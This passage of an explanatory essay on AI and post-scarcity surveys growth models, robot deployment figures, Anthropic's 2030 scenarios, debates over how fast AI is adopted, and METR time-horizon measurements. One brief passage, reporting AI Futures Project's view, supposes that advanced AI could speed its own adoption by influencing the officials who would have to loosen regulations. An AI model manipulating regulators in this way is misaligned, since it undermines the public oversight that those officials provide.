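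The elasticity between tasks is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital and labour replace each other, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also point to computers, whose share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, even as computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if extra computing were a poor substitute for everything else. If the elasticity were 1 or more, making even one task free would raise output without limit, and there is no sign of that after decades of cheap computing.

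### Weak links and work that growth can do without

Jones calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, however good the shuttle's other parts were. Similarly, people now have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

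In the past, spreading machines to new tasks seems to have mattered more than improving them at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if their existing machines had kept improving. The estimate is fragile because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, their method no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people.

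They then simulate three futures. In one, machines eventually do everything. In the second, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the third, people always do a small share of tasks, and growth ends up at the slow rate at which people themselves improve. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend, and the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from decades of growth figures which future was coming.

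In this model every task is a weak link, including running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Restrepo disagrees. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. Other work, which he calls supplementary, can stay fixed without its price soaring. He suggests that sheltering people and delivering goods are bottlenecks, while customer support and the work of judges are supplementary. If the last tasks left to people are supplementary, they won't slow growth.

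Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work, partly because he assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires. He also assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. For example, he thinks that even if a therapist's empathy is impossible to copy, a patient might still prefer an AI that is always available and as skilled as the world's best therapists.

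*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption about physical work. If computing power eventually stops growing, people can keep some physical bottleneck jobs because automating them costs too much. If it grows forever, high costs only delay full automation, and people keep these jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

Growth and post-scarcity can also depend on different tasks. An economy might expand for decades without more carers for people with dementia, but those people would still need care. Work that is supplementary in Restrepo's sense can thus be essential to the people it serves. A very rich society could meet this need by paying many former office workers to provide care, but it would not fit the usual definition of post-scarcity because people would still be doing so much of the work.

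### Machines that build machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks physical production could expand very quickly despite weak links. Today, a country that builds more factories soon runs out of people to staff them. If robots do the work, factories can produce their own workforce, and growth depends on how fast the whole system can copy itself. Writers on the subject call this an industrial explosion.

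Binder estimates the speed from American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. He assumes that robots and chips replace the workers, and uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow by reinvesting its output. He finds that it could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. If half of all output goes to people instead of new machines, the economy and the amount people receive both double every 20 months.

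Growth would start more slowly. If AGI arrived today, Binder thinks total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first get more expensive. Someone waiting for a cheap house might therefore be worse off in the early years of an industrial explosion than before it. Raising everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Binder expects this to be possible within about a decade of full automation.

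Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss an even faster version, with output eventually doubling every week. They divide the explosion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. At one doubling a week, output would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks, so limits on natural resources would presumably soon end such growth. The first phase is easier to imagine, and it bears directly on the bottleneck calculation because AI guidance would make it easier for workers to move to the tasks that machines can't do. For example, an AI could guide a former accountant through rewiring a house, step by step.

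Binder relies on such movement to answer the weak-link objection. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, those who lose their other work can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. His estimate is cautious compared with the formula above, which gives 72-fold growth at an elasticity of 0.3, but only 3.6-fold if nobody moves. Much of the disagreement between Jones and Binder therefore depends on whether displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, and whether there are enough machines to supply everything else.

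He also answers other objections. Minerals are plentiful, and mining is only about 1 percent of output. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could still double in closer to two years than one. He thinks slow adoption would cause a delay of a few years at most, and that a ban would only move the factories to places without one. The last claim seems the least certain, because his calculation covers what machines could build, not what governments would allow on their land.

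The weakest step is probably the one from AGI to robots. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a machine. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so he thinks the hardware is good enough and only a competent controller is missing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) also predicts general-purpose robots soon, around 2030, but for nearly the opposite reason: it argues that robot software can already learn well enough, given more data and computing power, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. This disagreement over whether hardware or software is holding robots back is a reason to doubt the date.

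In Jones's fastest simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, and annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, and attributes nearly all of the difference to disagreement about when robots will do general labour as well as a typical person. In its view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour.

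### Robots in 2026

Robots are spreading, but most are still specialised machines. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Manufacturers now have 152 robots for every 10,000 employees. South Korea has the highest ratio, with more than 1,000 for every 10,000. The number of humanoid robots, which are meant to do many kinds of work in places built for people, is growing far faster from a much lower base.

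| Kind of robot | Period | New units | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 2025 | over 600,000 | 11% |
| Professional service | 2025 | almost 250,000 | 24% |
| Humanoid | first half of 2026 | almost 25,000 | 432% |

The humanoid figures come from the market research firm IDC, as reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of just over 22,000 for the same half-year. *The global humanoid robot index* (HumanoidMegaHub, 2026) cites another firm's estimate of 16,000 for the third quarter, with most of the growth in places such as theme parks and shops.

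Most humanoid robots don't do ordinary work yet. IDC estimates that about 30 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026, or roughly 7,500, went into real-world work. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. In 2025, 16 percent of the 18,500 shipped, or about 3,000, went into real-world work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) gives a similar estimate from Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the 2025 humanoids do actual work.

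Humanoid robots do narrow jobs. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia. Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina before Figure retired them. Sellers notes that each deployment covers one task in one controlled area, and that 100,000 totes is a small volume for a large distribution centre.

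Company accounts suggest that customers are still mostly testing. Agility has the longest commercial record in the industry, yet Nexithon Technologies found that it earned only $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to start shipping in 2027, from a buyer with ties to the company. At $300,000 each, they cost ten times as much as the robot in Binder's example, which pays for itself in six weeks. His example assumes that the robot can fully replace a $30-an-hour worker and run around the clock. Employers need a robot that can do enough of a job, and price alone isn't the obstacle, since the average humanoid shipped in the first half of the year cost about $29,600.

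Mass production is starting anyway. Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk said it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, nearly as many as the whole industry shipped in half a year. Tesla plans to start selling them to other companies around the end of 2027. IDC expects the industry to ship more than 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030, but the research firm Gartner thinks fewer than 20 companies will be using them in full production in factories and supply chains by the end of 2028.

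Growth rates from such a small base are a poor guide to the date. If about 15,000 humanoids a year now go into real work, reaching 100 million a year, roughly the scale of the car industry, would take nearly 13 doublings. That would take about five years at the current growth rate of humanoid shipments, about 40 years at the rate for professional service robots, and more than 80 at the rate for industrial robots. Anthropic's model excludes robots, so it doesn't account for this range.

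So far, the evidence favours the order Moravec's paradox predicts, with cognitive work well ahead of physical work. Physical work in factories and warehouses is likely to be automated before work in homes and hospitals. Gartner expects most humanoid robots in production to work in tightly controlled settings, and Tesla intends to begin with industrial, dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock jobs. Renovating an old house or bathing a frail patient is different every time, and a mistake can injure someone. Manufactured goods should therefore get cheaper before building repairs and personal care do, though the investment boom Binder expects may first make those goods more expensive.

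## How a path of AI capability becomes a path of output

Even if we knew that AI would be able to do half of all office work by 2030, how well off people were by then would still depend on how often firms used AI for that work, how much they saved each time, and what the workers it replaced did next. Economists often combine these factors in much the same way but disagree about their values. Their estimates of AI's effect range from one or two percent of GDP over a decade to growth of more than 30 percent a year.

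### From tasks to GDP

In September 2026, Anthropic published a model of the American economy that lets people with very different expectations use the same equations. Korinek and Jones are two of its five authors. The model distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as reviewing one particular contract, because a firm may use AI for some contracts and not for others. Five numbers describe AI at any date:

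- Reach (m) is the share of the economy's work, measured by pay, that consists of tasks AI affects.
- Adoption (d) is the share of instances of those tasks in which people or firms actually use AI.
- Gain (a) is how much AI lowers the cost of each such instance.
- The automation share (ψ) is how often AI does the work alone instead of helping a person.
- The new-task ratio (ρ) is how many new tasks for people appear for each one that AI takes over.

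AI affects only cognitive occupations in this model, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. They employ about 62 percent of American workers.

Two formulas describe production:

- total output: Y = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))
- each instance: yᵢ = A × αL × labour + αK × capital

Here yᵢ is the amount of one instance, ωᵢ is its share of spending in 2024, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Anthropic sets at 0.5. At that value the first formula reduces to Y = 1 ÷ Σ(ωᵢ ÷ qᵢ), where qᵢ is yᵢ divided by its 2024 value and Y equals 1 in 2024. This is the rule from the bottleneck calculation, except that tasks no longer have equal weight.

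In the second formula, αL and αK are the productivities of labour and capital at that instance, and A is the economy's stock of ideas, which makes people more productive at everything. The plus sign means either a person or a machine can do the job, so firms pick whichever is cheaper. AI raises αL when it helps a worker and αK when it replaces one.

For small changes, the effect on productivity comes down to one multiplication, 0.6 × m × d × a, where 0.6 is labour's share of income. If AI affects 30 percent of work, people use it in 40 percent of instances, and the gain is 0.45, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. (The gain is a logarithm. A value of 0.45 means that an instance costs 36 percent less, or that whoever does it is 57 percent more productive.)

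Whether AI assists people or replaces them does not change this sum, but it greatly affects who gets the money. When AI replaces a person at a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the firm saves very little by switching.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic runs the model for a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario, and attaches no probabilities to them. These are the inputs for the start of 2030:

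| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption within that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of work and people used it in 10 percent of instances of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. To reach 30 percent in three and a half years, AI's share of work has to double every nine or ten months. The substantial scenario needs a doubling about every 14 months, and the modest one about every 28.

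Most of that increase has to come from adoption. In the extreme scenario, reach grows by a factor of 3.6 and adoption by a factor of 6. If reach grew as much as in the extreme scenario but adoption stayed at 10 percent, AI would do 5 percent of all work in 2030, barely more than in the modest scenario.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
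| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
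| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them. In the extreme scenario, productivity is 13 percent higher and the capital stock is 56 percent larger than they would be without AI. The extra capital adds more to GDP than the productivity gain does.

That makes the supply of capital one of the most important assumptions. Anthropic assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what machines earn. If it grew by only 1 percent, the same AI would leave GDP in the extreme scenario 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent higher, and the average wage 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30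 percent higher.

Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, their pay in the extreme scenario falls 42 percent below what it would have been without AI, but only 2.6 percent are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay ends up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed.

People in other occupations do well because the economy needs more of their work and AI can't do it. In the extreme scenario, an hour of office pay buys a third less of an electrician's or a home carer's time than it would have without AI. Many households can therefore find home repairs and care harder to afford even while GDP grows by 15 percent a year.

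Nearly all the extra income in that scenario goes to the owners of capital, since total pay is only half a percent higher than without AI. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore the income of the cognitive occupations to its level without AI, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent richer. Compensation would take a larger share of the extra income if AI replaced many people while saving little on each task. One such case keeps the substantial scenario's reach, adoption and gain, but assumes hardly any assistance, no new tasks and scarce capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, and compensating the cognitive occupations would take 84 percent of the increase.

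### Why faster invention adds so little by 2030

In Anthropic's model, faster invention raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario and by less in the others, though many people expect AI to transform the economy mainly by speeding up research.

In the model, research spending is a share of GDP that was 3.5 percent in 2024 and rises slowly with or without AI, so AI boosts research only by making the economy bigger. If GDP is 32 percent higher, so is the research budget. But a bigger budget raises only the growth rate of the stock of ideas, which starts at 1.67 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, that rate averages 2.02 percent over the year before 2030. An extra third of a percentage point for about a year adds very little to the stock.

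Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With the parameter values Anthropic uses, permanently doubling research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 27 percent. The extreme scenario's increase in research would eventually raise it by about 10 percent, but that would take decades.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that new ideas make people more productive but never make AI more capable or automate another task. Anthropic sets AI's progress as an input, so any acceleration from AI improving itself is already included there. The 0.6 percent is therefore an estimate of what ordinary invention adds on top, and doesn't measure how much AI research by AI matters. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the model, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that recursively improves itself.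 More than one of the economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how far AI could accelerate technology, and Anthropic says the effect is probably a lower bound.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out robots, which is its largest omission for post-scarcity. In the model, AI can't do the 38 percent of jobs outside the cognitive group, however capable it becomes, so full automation is impossible. Anthropic gives this as the main reason for stopping at 2030, since robots could matter a lot soon afterwards. The extreme scenario ends with an American economy about 40 percent larger than in mid-2026, which would be extraordinary growth but still far from post-scarcity.

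The model also leaves out demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to further job losses, so the model may understate unemployment. It also ignores the boost to spending from building data centres, which works in the opposite direction. It assumes that governments don't respond to any of this and that financial markets never crash.

Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed, or that the extreme one was more of a thought experiment. These disagreements are mostly about the model's inputs, and anyone who can quantify their view can rerun the model with it.

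### Why other estimates are so much lower or higher

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and the best-known sceptic, expects AI to raise American GDP by between 1.1 and 1.6 percent in total over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) calculates the productivity gain by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. This method follows from Hulten's theorem, which Anthropic also uses in its calculation.

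The gap must therefore come mainly from the inputs. Anthropic's modest scenario gives a similar rise in GDP with AI doing 4 percent of all work. The extreme scenario has 7.5 times as much work done with AI and a gain 2.7 times as large, which together make its rise in GDP 20 times as large.

Acemoglu used the estimates of exposure and savings that existed when he wrote, so his figure is closer to a forecast of the effect of firms adopting the AI of that time than of the effect of further AI progress. Anthropic's estimate for mid-2026 is 1.4 percent of all work, already about a third of the modest scenario's 4 percent.

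Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from a research group that studies AI trends, is at the other extreme. In it, automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year.

The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets out how this happens. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms, which together determine how much effective computing power the world has. Training AI on more of it widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running AI on more of it supplies more "digital workers" for those tasks. The workers raise output, and part of the output pays for the next round of investment. Output is

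Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

where A is technology, which stays constant, T is work, K is capital, F is something in fixed supply such as land, and α and μ set how much capital and land matter. T combines all tasks with an elasticity of about 0.6, close to Anthropic's 0.5. In tasks that AI can do, people and digital workers simply add up. In the rest there are only people. Since the world can build more digital workers by building more chips, labour gradually stops being scarce.

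*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent, which economists usually call "explosive", requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three pessimistic assumptions: AI developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never get past 30 percent of tasks, and people who lose their work to AI never take up any other. Under these assumptions, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

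In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI fully takes over 27 percent of the economy's work, and growth is 15 percent. Anthropic's model and GATE seem to predict similar growth from a given amount of automation, though the comparison is loose because growth also depends on how quickly AI's share of work is rising. They differ mostly on how fast automation comes. GATE's default run had world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves thought extremely unlikely.

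Three assumptions make GATE so fast. Firms start using AI for a task as soon as it can do it. Software can perfectly replace people in every task, including physical ones, without robots. And a single planner chooses the investment that is best for everyone in the long run, which in the model meant spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, puts the major AI firms' actual capital investment commitments that year at roughly $300 billion, about one eightieth as much. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. They think it partly reflects too little investment in AI worldwide, but they acknowledge that investors may see obstacles that the model leaves out.

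Another objection, from a commenter on *On not feeling the AGI*, is that GATE has only one consumer good. With many goods, people would spend a growing share of their income on whatever AI failed to make cheaper, and growth would slow (a Baumol effect). The objection has some force, but it also applies to Anthropic's model, and both models capture part of the effect because tasks that machines can't do limit total output. GATE also leaves out all technological progress except in AI, which makes its growth too low.

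GATE's explosive growth at the end follows from the further assumption that AI can eventually do every task given enough computing power. Jones and Tonetti drop this assumption in their third simulation.

### From growth rates to dates

The table shows how long output would take to reach ten times its present level at each growth rate, which makes the rates easier to compare. The tenfold level is illustrative and doesn't define post-scarcity, though it is close to Binder's estimate of how much more the world would have to produce for everyone to live like a wealthy American.

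| Growth per year | Roughly comparable to | Years to double | Years to tenfold | Year reached, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | modest scenario | 28 | 93 | 2120 |
| 3.5% | between modest and substantial | 20 | 67 | 2093 |
| 5.3% | substantial scenario | 13 | 45 | 2071 |
| 15% | extreme scenario | 5 | 16 | 2043 |
| 30% | explosive growth | 2.6 | 9 | 2035 |

Small differences in annual growth matter most when growth is slow. Raising growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent brings tenfold output forward by 26 years, while raising it from 15 to 30 percent brings it forward by about 8. Without AI, at 2 percent growth, tenfold output would take 116 years. If AI added Acemoglu's upper figure of 1.6 percent a decade indefinitely, it would take about 108.

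Growth is unlikely to stay constant for that long, and none of these models predicts that it will. Suppose instead that growth is 2.5 percent a year for 20 years and then jumps to 15 percent. Output reaches ten times today's level after about 33 years. If the jump comes ten years earlier, the wait falls to about 25 years. If the jump still comes after 20 years but growth before it is 3.5 percent, the wait shortens by less than a year and a half. If a jump like that is coming, its date matters far more than the growth rate before it.

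Output could rise tenfold without bringing post-scarcity, depending on which goods became plentiful and who received the income. A country that built enough homes and shared the gains widely might reach post-scarcity with only a fourfold rise.

### How much firms use AI so far

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. According to the Census Bureau figures that Anthropic used, 18 percent of American firms did so in late 2025. *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of surveyed firms in the United States, Britain and two other countries used AI. The gap is probably due in part to small firms, which make up most of any simple count. Weighting the Census firms by number of employees raises the figure from 18 to 32 percent.

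How much people use AI matters more for output than how many have tried it, and the evidence on how much they use it is more consistent. In the NBER survey, more than two thirds of top executives used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week, or less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. That is at least in the same range as Anthropic's estimate that people did 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026.

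More than 80 percent of the firms in the NBER survey said that AI had not changed their employment or productivity over the previous three years. If AI does 1.4 percent of all work, Anthropic's multiplication gives an economy-wide productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, which few managers would notice. The survey result doesn't show that the effect will stay small. The three scenarios barely differ until the end of 2027, so a firm that sees no effect in 2026 could be in any of them.

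Measured productivity can fall when firms first adopt a new technology. Liberty Street Economics describes a "productivity J-curve", in which a firm bears the costs of the technology before it gets the benefits. For example, a hospital that adopts AI may spend a year retraining staff and reorganising its records, raising its costs while treating no more patients than before.

National productivity figures may already show some gains from AI. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review of the evidence, at first found none, but concluded in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, that gains were starting to appear. Productivity rises and falls for many reasons, though, and one revision can't separate AI's effect from the others.

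### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will spread slowly however fast it improves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that AI benefits or harms people when it is deployed, not when it is developed. Many steps lie between development and deployment, and people can slow down or redirect each one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see less reason to worry about the speed of AI development, and believe this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

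Some of their evidence comes from decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, for detecting sepsis, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their crashes.

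Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a related argument about software engineering in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. AI is most capable in this field, and people have adopted it exceptionally fast. If AI replaced a profession once it got good enough, it should have replaced software engineers first. They argue that the evidence is already strong enough to reject the idea of such a threshold.

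AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis detector, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The paper cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It also argues that self-driving cars took so long because AI learned inefficiently, and that future AI might learn to drive in a few months, as teenagers do.

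The two sides also interpret adoption figures differently. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, while only 20 percent used personal computers three years after their launch. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a computer cost far more to try, and that AI use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. *AI is not normal technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons than PCs, and that they spread within years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of adults miss AI that companies build into their own systems.

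The figures for doctors and lawyers measure how many of them have used AI, not how much of their work it does. A doctor who checks one treatment plan a week with ChatGPT counts as a user but sees no more patients than before. In Anthropic's terms, d can be close to zero even in a profession where nearly everyone has tried AI.

AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about AI companies, which face few rules, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models. If AI speeds up their research enough, it could become far more capable before most other firms have adopted much of it. It could then help remove the obstacles to adoption, for example by influencing the officials who would have to loosen regulations. AI Futures Project concedes that factories are harder, because they need robots and rebuilding, but doesn't consider this insurmountable.

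Which side is right probably depends on the market. An accounting firm that hands most of its work to AI can cut its prices and take customers from slower rivals, which pushes them to adopt AI too. But a builder with robots still needs planning permission, and a patient can't go to an AI surgeon that no regulator has approved. The most cautious institution can hold everyone back in such markets, which include housing and health care, both necessary for post-scarcity.

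## What measurements show about the current pace

The date of post-scarcity also depends on how fast AI's abilities are growing, because firms and regulators can't adopt abilities that AI doesn't have. The best-known measure, from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI, which built the GATE model, instead combines many tests into a single score. By both measures, AI has improved faster since about 2024, but most of the tests involve computer work with a checkable answer.

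### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The researchers collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and a result that a computer can score. They pay professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) The AI then attempts each task six times. Finally, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

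chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The length of task an AI can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. Todd's spring 2026 post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 14 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only one hour at 80 percent. A firm that can't cheaply check the AI's work would therefore have to give it tasks much shorter than 14 hours.

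A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to the next. When METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, the model always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also times people who are new to each task, like freelancers on the first day of a contract. An employee who already knew the project would probably finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

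### From seven months to less than four

When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, the same rate that O'Neill and colleagues used. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

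| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for recent models, whichever tasks METR uses. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* had already put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

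But the choice of tasks also affects the answer. On the enlarged collection, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The models themselves hadn't changed, yet the trend since 2023 became steeper. (The 2019–2025 figure hardly moved, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.)

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 110 days. That is longer than the 89 days estimated in January, but the two estimates use different tasks and cover different periods, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

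The next table shows how much these differences matter. The last column shows how long AI would take to get from tasks of one working week to tasks of one working year, which are 50 times as long.

| Doubling time | Growth in the horizon per year | From one-week to one-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.0 years |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| 110 days | 10 times | 1.7 years |
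| 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |

The three faster estimates differ by less than eight months. Because the transition might take decades, whether the trend continues matters more than which estimate is right.

### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

The method works only if there are enough tasks that the AI fails. Even the enlarged collection had just 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model can do nearly everything in the collection, the task length at which it would fail half the time is outside the range of the data.

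Claude Opus 4.6 came close to that point in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the ends of that interval are about 16 months of progress apart. When METR added the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

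Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. To time five people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for five months of skilled work, and some of the people might fail the task.

The human timings are another weakness. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in these timings. Errors that affect all tasks alike could more than double or halve every horizon. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time.

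The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then seem shorter than they are, and the horizon would presumably seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new collection with much longer tasks and added tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Two kinds of task are too few to estimate a trend, and both reflect METR's own interest in AI research. But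 they show that a model can have a time horizon of a working week and still be bad at work that a person might finish in less time. Faisal reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the same gap in its own data.

### One scale from many tests

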